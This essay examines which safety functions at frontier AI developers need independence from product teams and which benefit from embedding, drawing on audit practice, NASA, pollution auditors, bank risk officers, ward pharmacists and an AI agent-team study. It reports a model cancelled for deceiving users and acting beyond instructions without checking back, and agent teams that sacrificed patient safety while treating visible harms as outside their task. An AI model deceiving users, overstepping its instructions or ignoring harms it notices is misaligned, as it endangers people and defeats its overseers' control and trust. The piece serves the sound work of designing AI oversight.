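# Which safety functions at frontier AI developers need independence and which benefit from embedding

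## The four safety functions, and what independence and embedding mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They employ safety staff, who test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended, build barriers against misuse and investigate failures. Some of these staff work inside the teams responsible for products, while others work separately. Both arrangements have drawbacks, which may differ from one kind of safety work to another.

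Suppose a tester finds, a week before a launch, that the new model misleads users about what it has done. If the tester reports to a manager who is also responsible for the launch date, that manager stands to lose if acting on the finding delays the launch. If the tester reports to someone else, that person has less to lose from a delay but may also know the model less well and hear of the problem later.

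OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in September 2026, when it dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Internal testing revealed the problems, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) noted that the news broke a day before the company's annual developer conference. For a finding to stop a launch, somebody has to run the test, record the result and take it to a person with the authority to say no, and that person has to accept the consequences. People responsible for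 revenue can influence any of those steps.

### One model from training to use

A safety function is a distinct kind of safety work with its own output. Four of them apply to a model between training and everyday use, and they overlap in time.

Pre-deployment risk assessment means testing a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies before release, starting while it is still in training, and writing up what the results imply. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear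 weapons. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test would make it look safer than it is. They then compare the result with the threshold.

The output is a risk report, which executives read when they decide on release and safeguard engineers read to learn what they have to block. Outsiders may get a version too. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a safety and security report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

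Release sign-off is the recorded decision that the company may use or sell the model, under stated conditions. It belongs with risk assessment because the risk report is the evidence for it, but a company can have different people write the report and make the decision. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework, for instance, required safeguards before deployment for models past its "High" threshold, and during development as well for models past its "Critical" threshold. Employees often use a model before customers do, so some of the risk comes before launch.

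Over the same period, researchers carry out alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards what its developer intends. The term also covers the research behind this training. The training produces behaviours such as asking before acting outside a task, or admitting that a task could not be finished. Product teams use these behaviours directly because they are part of what the teams sell. Jain described faults in trained behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers can find such faults, but removing them requires changing the training.

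Misuse safeguards are technical measures that stop people from using a model to do serious harm. Engineers filter requests and answers, check who holds an account, and monitor usage for suspicious patterns. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include measures to prevent misuse after release. This work produces a system that runs alongside the product every day, and the product team has to deal with its side effects, because a filter that blocks too much turns away legitimate customers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, overlaps with alignment because it uses alignment training to prevent misuse.

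Incident review means finding out what happened, and why, after a model or safeguard fails. Such failures are not rare. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) pointed to numerous entries in a public database of AI incidents, several of them rated "moderate" or "severe". The review produces an incident finding, which explains the causes and what should change. Engineers use the finding to make repairs, testers can turn it into a new test, and executives can use it to judge whether the original sign-off was sound. An honest finding may therefore have to criticise the testers, the trainers, the safeguard engineers or the executive who signed.

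### Production pressure

Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on decisions that also affect safety. It can weaken testing even if nobody orders a tester to hide anything. If the launch date is fixed and training runs late, testing may be cut short. If a competitor has just released something better, people are more inclined to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

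The pace of releases gives some idea of its strength. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cited an estimate that a major model release came roughly every 110 days. OpenAI moved faster than that in September 2026, launching GPT-6 Astra early in the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October.

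David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one person's account, though he was unusually well placed to give it. OpenAI had cancelled a launch on safety grounds only days before, but a company can stop a model with an obvious fault and still give its testers too little time to find subtle ones.

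### The parts of independence

Independence means freedom from the people who answer for a product's deadline or revenue. It has several parts, and a company can grant some without the others. Internal auditors, who check a company's own controls and report to its board, have described most of them. Their international association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), wrote *Chief Audit Executive’s Guide to Domain III* (2024) for heads of audit who have to negotiate these terms with their employers.

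The reporting line determines who receives a finding. According to the guide, a board without a direct line from the auditor cannot be sure of getting an unbiased view. Control over the auditor's appointment and removal also matters. If senior managers can dismiss the head of audit without the board's input, the head may seem to report to the board only "in form but not substance".

Pay is a less visible source of pressure. Managers usually prepare the performance review and the salary decision, and the guide recommends that boards contribute to both. At an AI developer, shares in the company can give even a well-protected tester a financial stake in the launch. When managers refuse an auditor's request for a larger budget, the auditor takes it to the board, which either provides the money or knowingly accepts that some risks will go unchecked. For people who test AI models, the budget includes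 computing power and time to test the finished model.

Access to information covers records, data and staff, and at an AI developer it also covers unreleased versions of the model and logs of its use. According to the guide, limits on access can be a sign that managers are worried about something and would rather the board did not know. Finally, the right to speak outside the company concerns whether an employee may take a concern to a regulator, an independent researcher or the public while still employed there.

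Many people have some of these parts without the rest. An outside testing firm has its own managers and hires its own staff, but it sees only what the developer lets it see. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and that an audit typically covers a single point in time. A safety team within the research division has ready access to the model, but its boss wants to release it. Non-executive directors have as much formal power as anyone in the company because they can replace the chief executive, but they work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

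### Degrees of embedding

Embedding means placing safety staff inside the team that builds the model or product, so that they share its tools, meetings and goals. Staff can be embedded to different degrees. A permanent member reports to the team's lead, and their success depends on the team's. A seconded specialist joins for some months and then returns to their home department, which can keep control of their pay and performance review throughout. A regular attendee comes to planning meetings and reads the team's documents but takes no tasks from its lead.

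In the case of the model that misleads its users, a permanent member might have noticed the problem weeks earlier in a half-finished version and settled it with a colleague the same afternoon, perhaps without any written record. A regular attendee would hear of it only if someone brought it up. But when the launch slips, only the permanent member misses a target.

Close contact alone does not destroy independence. The IIA says in a position paper that auditors need regular contact with managers for their work to be relevant, and that "independence does not imply isolation". A reviewer could attend every meeting of a product team and still depend on the board for their job. It is harder to judge a team's work while sharing its goals, so the tension is greatest for permanent members of the team.

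### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists in risk, law or compliance who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Internal audit provides assurance, which means evidence-backed statements to a board or the public that risk controls work.

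The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% of respondents worked in organisations that followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so its popularity is weak evidence at best that it works. The IIA revised the model on 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision kept the core structure. The EU's code of practice asks AI developers for something similar. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, signatories spread responsibility for risk over five levels, starting with the board or another independent body in its supervisory role, followed by executive management.

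The lines describe roles, and one function can involve all three. For the four safety functions, a plausible division looks like this.

| Function | First line: build and manage | Second line: advise and challenge | Third line: audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and release sign-off | Research and product managers test the model and propose a release | Risk specialists question the tests and the conclusions | Auditors check that the company followed its own release policy |
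| Alignment training | Researchers train the behaviour | Specialists test it with methods the trainers did not choose | Auditors check that test results reached the people who decide |
| Misuse safeguards | Engineers build and run filters and monitoring | Specialists try to break them | Auditors check that known gaps get closed |
| Incident review | Engineers contain the failure and repair it | Investigators establish the causes | Auditors check that the recommended changes happened |

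Real developers do not divide so neatly. Schuett lists technical safety teams among those that could do the second line's work of advising and challenging, but says they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and on balance advises against giving them the role. Much of their work also belongs to the first line, where the people who build a product manage its risks. Schuett's examples of first-line work include fine-tuning a model on selected data and restricting access to it. Yet these teams also have the skill to judge the results of that work. Critics of the three lines model in banking complained that second-line staff often lacked the expertise to challenge the first line, and an AI developer that kept its best safety researchers out of the second line could have the same problem.

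The Three Lines Model fits worst when one team both builds a safeguard and judges whether it works. Under the IIA's rules, internal auditors decline to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. The model does not impose that rule on the other two lines, which organisations may blend or separate as they see fit. Some banks created units between the first and second lines, known as line "1.5" or "1B", and *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, warned that such units can dilute or fragment responsibility. A safety team that trains an AI model, tests it and then writes its risk report is in much the same position.

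Release sign-off is a management decision, and the IIA's auditors protect their independence by making no such decisions. Second-line specialists can have their own reporting line to the board, but the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management" because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. By that reasoning, a safety team with a veto over launches would count as part of management, however separate it was from the product teams.

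## How to decide whether a function should be independent or embedded

Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of management's decisions. Safety staff at an AI developer can hardly do that, because a warning about a model is useful only if it reaches the people deciding what to do with the model. NASA faced the same difficulty after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators concluded that the agency had failed to balance safety against intense production pressure, and Congress wanted to know whether NASA's planned reforms to its safety office would fix that.

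Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, recalls that congressional staff then surprised him by asking how to design a safety organisation that can stand up to such pressure. He studies how people manage risk in complex systems and had given the investigators some of his ideas. His answer explains why neither full independence nor full embedding works for safety staff in general, and suggests what to ask about any particular kind of safety work.

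### Four requirements that conflict

Woods wants a separate group to look for signs that an organisation is drifting towards an accident. When deadlines tighten, people put off work whose benefits are distant, which often includes safety work, and safety margins shrink without anyone deciding that they should. Different teams hold different pieces of the evidence, and each piece has an innocent explanation, so someone has to search for the pattern. In one study Woods cites, skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather, while less skilled ones react to whatever comes up. Managers trying to meet a launch date rarely have time to search like this.

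The safety group has to be independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. It also has to be involved in everyday decisions, such as whether to waive a technical standard, whether a vehicle is ready to fly, or what counts as an anomaly. It must be informed, which means gathering its own evidence of how people work, since that often differs from the written procedure. And it must be informative enough to change how managers see the risk and give them some idea of where to spend money on reducing it.

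These requirements conflict, as Woods stresses. A group outside the chain of command can question managers freely but hears less about what is happening. Even if it is represented in senior management, it can be cut off from operations, and managers who feel threatened can keep it busy compiling useless statistics. A group that attends every meeting learns far more but needs the goodwill of the people it is supposed to question. Woods settles for a "quasi-independent" group, which leaves open how much independence and how much involvement a given job needs.

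Woods calls the usual failure the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". The safety group throws cold water when it raises an awkward question that halts progress towards a deadline. Its gun is empty if it has no answer when managers reasonably ask what they should do instead with the time and money they have. Suppose a tester reports that a new AI model deceives its users but has no idea how to retrain it. The product team learns that talking to the tester brings delay and no help, and it may not call next time. Safety groups grow bolder after an accident, he says, then lose influence as memories fade and production pressure returns. NASA went through this before it lost *Challenger* in 1986 and again before it lost *Columbia*.

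Woods's remedy is to give the safety group funds that do not pass through headquarters, and to have someone outside the normal chain of command choose its leaders and hold them to account. The group should also be able to spend those funds on helping the operating teams, for example by training them to respond to anomalies, so that it offers them more than objections. Woods admits that this is hard for an organisation's leaders. They have to fund a group that questions their own decisions, and give it the most money when schedules and budgets are tightest, because safety margins erode fastest then.

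Woods argues all of this from accident reports and research on decision-making. He did not compare organisations built to his design with others. He also had a single safety organisation in mind, whereas an AI developer has several safety functions and can arrange each one differently.

### Five questions to ask of a function

Whether a function should be independent or embedded depends on whether it judges work or does it. An engineer who writes a filter to block dangerous requests is doing work, while someone who decides whether the filter is good enough for release is judging it. People who do the work need to be near the product, if only to avoid being unprepared. People who judge it need some distance, and above all should not judge their own work. Since one person may do both in the same afternoon, this test makes more sense for tasks than for job titles.

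Whether a function should be independent depends partly on who loses from an unwelcome result. If a test goes badly, someone may lose a launch date, a bonus or the board's confidence. If that person is the tester or the tester's boss, the company should expect softer findings, even from honest testers.

A function needs a separate check when its errors are slow to show, because the team can't rely on quick feedback to correct them. A filter that blocks ordinary customers produces complaints within hours, and the team will fix it whether or not anyone independent is watching. But a wrong judgement about a rare catastrophe may look exactly like a right one for years. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how this happened at NASA. Cuts to safety work seldom lead to an accident straight away, so managers conclude that the cuts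 did no harm and make more.

The more a function depends on daily knowledge of a team's work, the more an outsider will miss, however honest they are. An outsider with the right tools can measure some things, but others make sense only to someone who knows why the team changed a setting last week.

One reason to make a function independent is that closeness to the builders can spoil its result. A teacher who has seen the exam can raise students' marks without improving their understanding, and a developer can likewise fit a model to a test that its trainers know. This harm comes from shared information, so it can happen even when nobody has anything to lose from a bad result.

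The answers to these questions will often conflict. For example, judging whether a new model is dangerous takes close knowledge of the model, which favors embedding, but the answer may cost the developer a lot of money, which favors independence. Studies in which researchers changed the arrangement and measured the results can help show how much weight each question deserves, though most come from fields far from AI.

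### Who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

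*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if that changed. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the measurements. Other plants reported paying around 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would usually have cost. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

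Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants were complying when they were not. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

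Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues also compared the reports of audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, and found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. Differences in honesty or skill between auditors can't easily explain this, so it is the best available evidence that an auditor's findings depend on who pays for the audit.

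Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody can say how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A higher fee alone would leave room for bribes. With repeat measurements alone, an auditor who hoped to be rehired could still build a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Some false reporting continued even under the whole package. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

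An AI developer that chooses its outside tester, sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract has recreated much of the old Gujarat system, and making the tester a separate legal entity does little to change that. But the Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants by a standard method, on three visits a year of about a day each, and a second team could check their readings by repeating them. Where there is no agreed way to measure a danger, two honest teams may reach different results, and it becomes difficult to pay testers for accuracy. The Gujarat regulator had also cut off the power or water of roughly one plant in ten in the year before the experiment, which gave the other plants a reason to care what an auditor wrote.

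### Standing inside the company: bank risk officers

Safety staff at AI developers are mostly employees, so a closer parallel is a bank's chief risk officer, an executive whose job is to monitor and restrain the risks taken by people who earn large bonuses for taking them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* whether this officer's standing predicted how well a bank came through the financial crisis.

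They studied 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007, and built an index for each from six facts. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether an independent member had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average risk committee.

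Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had a smaller share of bad loans. By 2008 every bank in the sample had someone who met the study's broad definition of a risk officer, so the remaining differences were largely in rank, pay and the board's attention.

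This does not show that strong risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make cautious loans. Ellul and Yerramilli raise this possibility, and some of their evidence supports it. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the years that followed, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, a stronger risk function was still associated with lower tail risk. This comparison controls for the permanent parts of a bank's culture, but a newly alarmed board may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest holdings at the same time.

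The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test by requiring American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk in either comparison, and one gave weak evidence that adding a risk officer increased it.

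Banks may have filled the posts to satisfy the regulator and carried on as before, or they may have appointed people who could not spot a serious problem. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a more troubling explanation. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took on more risk, measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", the feeling that one responsible act entitles a person to a less responsible one. The same could happen at an AI developer if its executives treated the existence of a safety team as a reason to worry less.

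Together, the bank studies suggest that creating a post is not enough, and that the holder's standing might be what matters. Only the first claim has much support, because no one has assigned standing at random. Standing is also different from independence. An executive among the five best-paid people in a bank can get a hearing but has a good deal to lose by spoiling a profitable year, and being given the job of objecting does not by itself change that.

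### Daily knowledge: pharmacists and factory floors

Hospital pharmacists traditionally check a prescription after the doctor has written it, often knowing little about the patient. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (Leape et al., 1999) describes an intensive-care unit where the check happened earlier. A senior pharmacist joined the unit's doctors and nurses on their rounds, stayed in the unit for the rest of the morning, and was on call throughout the day.

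Cases in which an avoidable prescribing error harmed a patient fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop of 66%. In a coronary unit that had no pharmacist on its rounds, the rate rose from 10.9 to 12.4 over the same period. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations.

The researchers randomly chose only which patients' medical records to read, so this was not a randomised trial, though people sometimes describe it as one. One unit got the pharmacist and one did not, and something else may have changed in the first unit between the two periods, which were more than a year apart. Similar results elsewhere make a fluke less likely. Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* reported a 78% fall in preventable drug harm when pharmacists joined rounds on general wards at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues'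 *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* found fewer prescribing errors and less resulting harm in the Netherlands, where hospitals work differently.

The Boston unit needed no extra staff because the pharmacist spent existing hours on the ward instead of correcting orders that had already reached the pharmacy. Leape and colleagues think the arrangement worked because the advice arrived while the doctor was still deciding and included a usable alternative, such as another drug or a different dose. The pharmacist also found problems that checking written orders would not have revealed, including twelve faults in the pharmacy's own systems and six harmful events that would probably have gone unnoticed.

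This evidence doesn't show what happens when following advice means a large loss. A doctor who changes a dose loses a minute, makes the patient safer, and delays no one's deadline. The 99% acceptance rate suggests that doctors had little reason to object, although the pharmacist might also have held back the suggestions they would have disliked most. Leape and colleagues warn that success depended on personal relations and on staff who were open to the idea. Those relations would come under more strain if the pharmacist's advice regularly cost the unit three months' income.

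*Safety and Organizational Design Factors* (Lauver and Trank, 2012) looked for a similar effect across whole organisations. It surveyed senior managers at 54 American organisations, mostly manufacturers, on how far responsibility for safety lay with individual departments instead of one central office. It then compared their answers with five years of injury records, weighted by severity, for the 48 organisations that supplied complete data. After controlling for size and industry, organisations that spread responsibility more widely had fewer injuries. The standardised coefficient was −0.37 (90% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.15), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none.

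Lauver and Trank's explanation, which the pharmacist study also suggests, is that people near the work know its dangers and can react at once. But injuries were also fewer where pay, appraisals and training supported safety instead of contradicting it (−0.29, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.05). Lauver and Trank argue that handing safety to local teams does little good if the company still rewards those teams for output alone.

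This is a small survey of volunteers, recruited through business associations and safety councils in one Midwestern state. The managers were describing their own organisations, and one of the five items used to measure decentralisation was whether people saw safety as everyone's concern, which is as much an attitude as a structure. The causation could also run backwards, since a company with few injuries may be more comfortable leaving safety to its departments. The injuries were mostly everyday ones, most commonly sprains and strains, which workers usually notice the same day. Local control is reasonable for dangers that become apparent so quickly, but the survey provides little evidence about disasters that happen once in a decade.

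Dulac and colleagues explain why such disasters may be different. When the parts of a system depend closely on one another, decisions that make sense locally can combine into an accident. Their example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour's design, cargo and passenger handling, the timetable and how the crew ran the ship. None of them could see how their choices affected the others', and moving those decisions closer to the work would not have given anyone a view of the whole system.

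They also describe a useful compromise from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one to go ahead. This local authority carries little risk, since a mistaken abort only uses some fuel and requires another approach. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer pause a release but not approve one, although a pause would cost much more than an aborted landing.

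### A view of the whole: teams of AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. A researcher can have the same team of agents do the same job about thirty times under each of a dozen arrangements, which would be close to impossible with people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out why a group of agents often behaves less safely than one agent working alone.

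In their main task, the agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent acted as project manager and split the job among eight coders. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 sent home at $500 each, the average came to $1,445. The researchers recorded what the agents gave up.

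Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than when the model worked alone. The gaps for two less capable models were about 1 and 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so capability did not predict how a team would behave.

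Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, nor did adding dedicated reviewers or having the manager review the code, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one of the coders responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

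The transcripts suggest why. Agents in an ordinary team seldom ran the finished software on real data, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they often treated the problem as outside their assignment. A safety lead made the team more likely to test the software, notice harms and fix them, and these three behaviours accounted for about three-quarters of the lead's benefit. They accounted for only 6% of the document's benefit, and the researchers infer that the document made each coder more cautious. This explanation held up less well on the news task. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation also improved the results of the model with the clearest gap. This suggests that a lead with authority over the whole project can be effective inside the team or alongside it.

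This complicates the sorting questions' distinction between judging work and doing it. The reviewers judged separate pieces, each of which could be fine even though the whole was dangerous. The lead judged the whole and could also repair it. A company that completely separates judging from doing may end up with careful reviewers but nobody responsible for the result.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to people. The agents had no salary, no promotion to lose and no colleague to disappoint, and they couldn't be fired for reporting bad news, so the experiment hardly tests the pressure that corrupted the Gujarat audits. A human safety lead rarely has permission to rewrite any colleague's code. The researchers made the conflict between safety and cost unavoidable, whereas real teams can often find more money or time. Every team consisted of copies of one model, which may well share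 the same blind spots, so the failure of peer review among them is a poor guide to review by people with different training. The finding that a job everybody shares can go undone, which psychologists had long since observed in people, may transfer.

### A worked example

The studies distinguish two parts of a safety assessor's job, seeing problems and reporting them. The pharmacist saw more by being on the ward, and the pollution auditors reported more once the factories stopped paying them. Let *s* be the chance that an assessor sees a problem, and *r* the chance that an assessor who sees it reports it in time. If a problem is stopped only when both happen, the chance of stopping it is *s* × *r*. The figures below are invented for illustration.

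| Assessor | Sees it (*s*) | Reports it in time (*r*) | Stops it (*s* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessor, deadline at stake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Outsider with little access, deadline at stake | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Independent assessor with full access, deadline at stake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Embedded engineer, no deadline at stake | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

With a deadline at stake, the embedded assessor and the outsider do about equally badly. The embedded assessor sees nearly every problem but reports only half of them, while the outsider sees only half but would report nearly all of those. The share of problems stopped depends on the share seen multiplied by the share of those reported, so a moderate loss of closeness can be worth accepting for a large gain in candour. The independent assessor with full access sees slightly less than the embedded assessor and reports slightly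 less of what they see than the outsider would, but stops far more problems than either.

When a defect won't make anyone miss a deadline, there is little reason for separation. The embedded engineer reports almost everything and still has the advantage of being close to the work. An independent assessor who became equally willing to report would reach only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The same embedded engineer can therefore be the best choice for one kind of problem and a poor choice for another.

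An embedded assessor with *s* at 0.9 needs an *r* of 0.8 to match the independent one, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A company that believes its embedded staff would report at least four in five of the serious problems they find in the week before a launch has a case for leaving them where they are. It would need some evidence for that belief, and the Gujarat factories are a reason not to rely on the assessor's own word.

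The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that someone acts on every report, but an executive can read a warning and launch anyway. It leaves out false alarms, which cost money and teach people to stop listening. It also leaves out the problems an embedded engineer prevents by raising concerns informally at the design stage, and it gives a typing error the same weight as a catastrophe. Also, *s* and *r* are not really separate. An assessor who dreads the answer may not look very hard, and colleagues may stop sharing information with one who reports too much, which is how Woods's safety groups end up counting things that do not matter.

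The model also covers only one assessor at a time, while a company can have two. If the embedded assessor (0.45) and the independent one with full access (0.72) both review an AI system before launch, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.55 × 0.28 = 0.154, so together they would stop about 85% of problems. In practice their failures are likely to be related, because they may run the same tests, rely on the same documents or hear the same reassuring explanation from the same engineer, and the second assessor adds less the more they share.

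## Assessing a model's risks before release

Pre-deployment risk assessors can hardly avoid relying on the same sources, because almost everything they need comes from the people who built the model. The builders have the model, the tools for running it and the knowledge of how they trained it, and they generally want to release it.

Assessing a model's risks takes six steps. Assessors choose which threats to assess, build tests for them, draw out the model's full ability, interpret the results, write the risk report and have someone challenge it. They need help from the people who built the model at every step, but those people should not make some of the decisions.

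### Choosing the threats

An assessor begins with threat models, which describe how an AI model could contribute to serious harm. Each specifies who would cause the harm, what they would do and which of the model's abilities they would need. An amateur trying to make a nerve agent needs different help from a gang trying to shut down a hospital's computers, so the two threats need different tests. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered four threat models in 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers.

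The people who build a model can improve the list of threats to test for, since they know which skills they trained hardest and how their colleagues already use the unreleased version. They also have a reason to keep the list short. A missing threat is harder to spot than a bad test, because there is no result for anyone to question.

In May 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic had written in its previous risk report about automated research and development, the danger that AI takes over or greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation. By the autumn METR was measuring such a speed-up at Anthropic.

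Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can only partly choose which risks to assess. The code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others. A fixed list can go out of date, but developers can't drop an inconvenient risk from it shortly before a launch.

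### Building the tests

The simplest tests give the model tasks that someone would have to complete to cause harm, and count how often it succeeds. Other tests compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. The model's builders supply the computing power and the software through which the model uses tools. They can also find out which published tests have leaked into the training data, and an assessor who doesn't know this may mistake memorized answers for ability.

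Builders should have much less say over which tests count. They know the model's weak spots and may unintentionally let this bias their choice of tests. They can also fit a model to any test they have seen, so some tests have to be held out, meaning that the people who train the model never see them. As a result, whoever writes a held-out test cannot ask the trainers whether it makes sense.

Shorter testing gives weaker evidence about a model's risks, which readers of a risk report can easily miss. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 straight failures, the same reasoning puts the limit at about 1%. In both cases the assessor can truthfully write that the model never succeeded, so if a manager cuts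 the testing short, that statement can stay the same while the evidence behind it becomes much weaker.

Capable models cause the opposite problem by passing every test. By August 2026 they had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, scoring so near the top that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary for security readers. Three months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in this area were also getting harder to measure.

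When a model is too capable for existing tests to measure, assessors have to ask people about it, and the people who know most are those who built it. Assessments of the most capable models therefore depend more on their builders. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how they used the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

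### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough. Testers try to rule out the second explanation by giving the model good tools, rewording their requests, allowing many attempts and sometimes training it further on the task. They also need a version of the model without refusal training. Otherwise they may learn only that the model declines to help, and someone could later find a way around the refusals.

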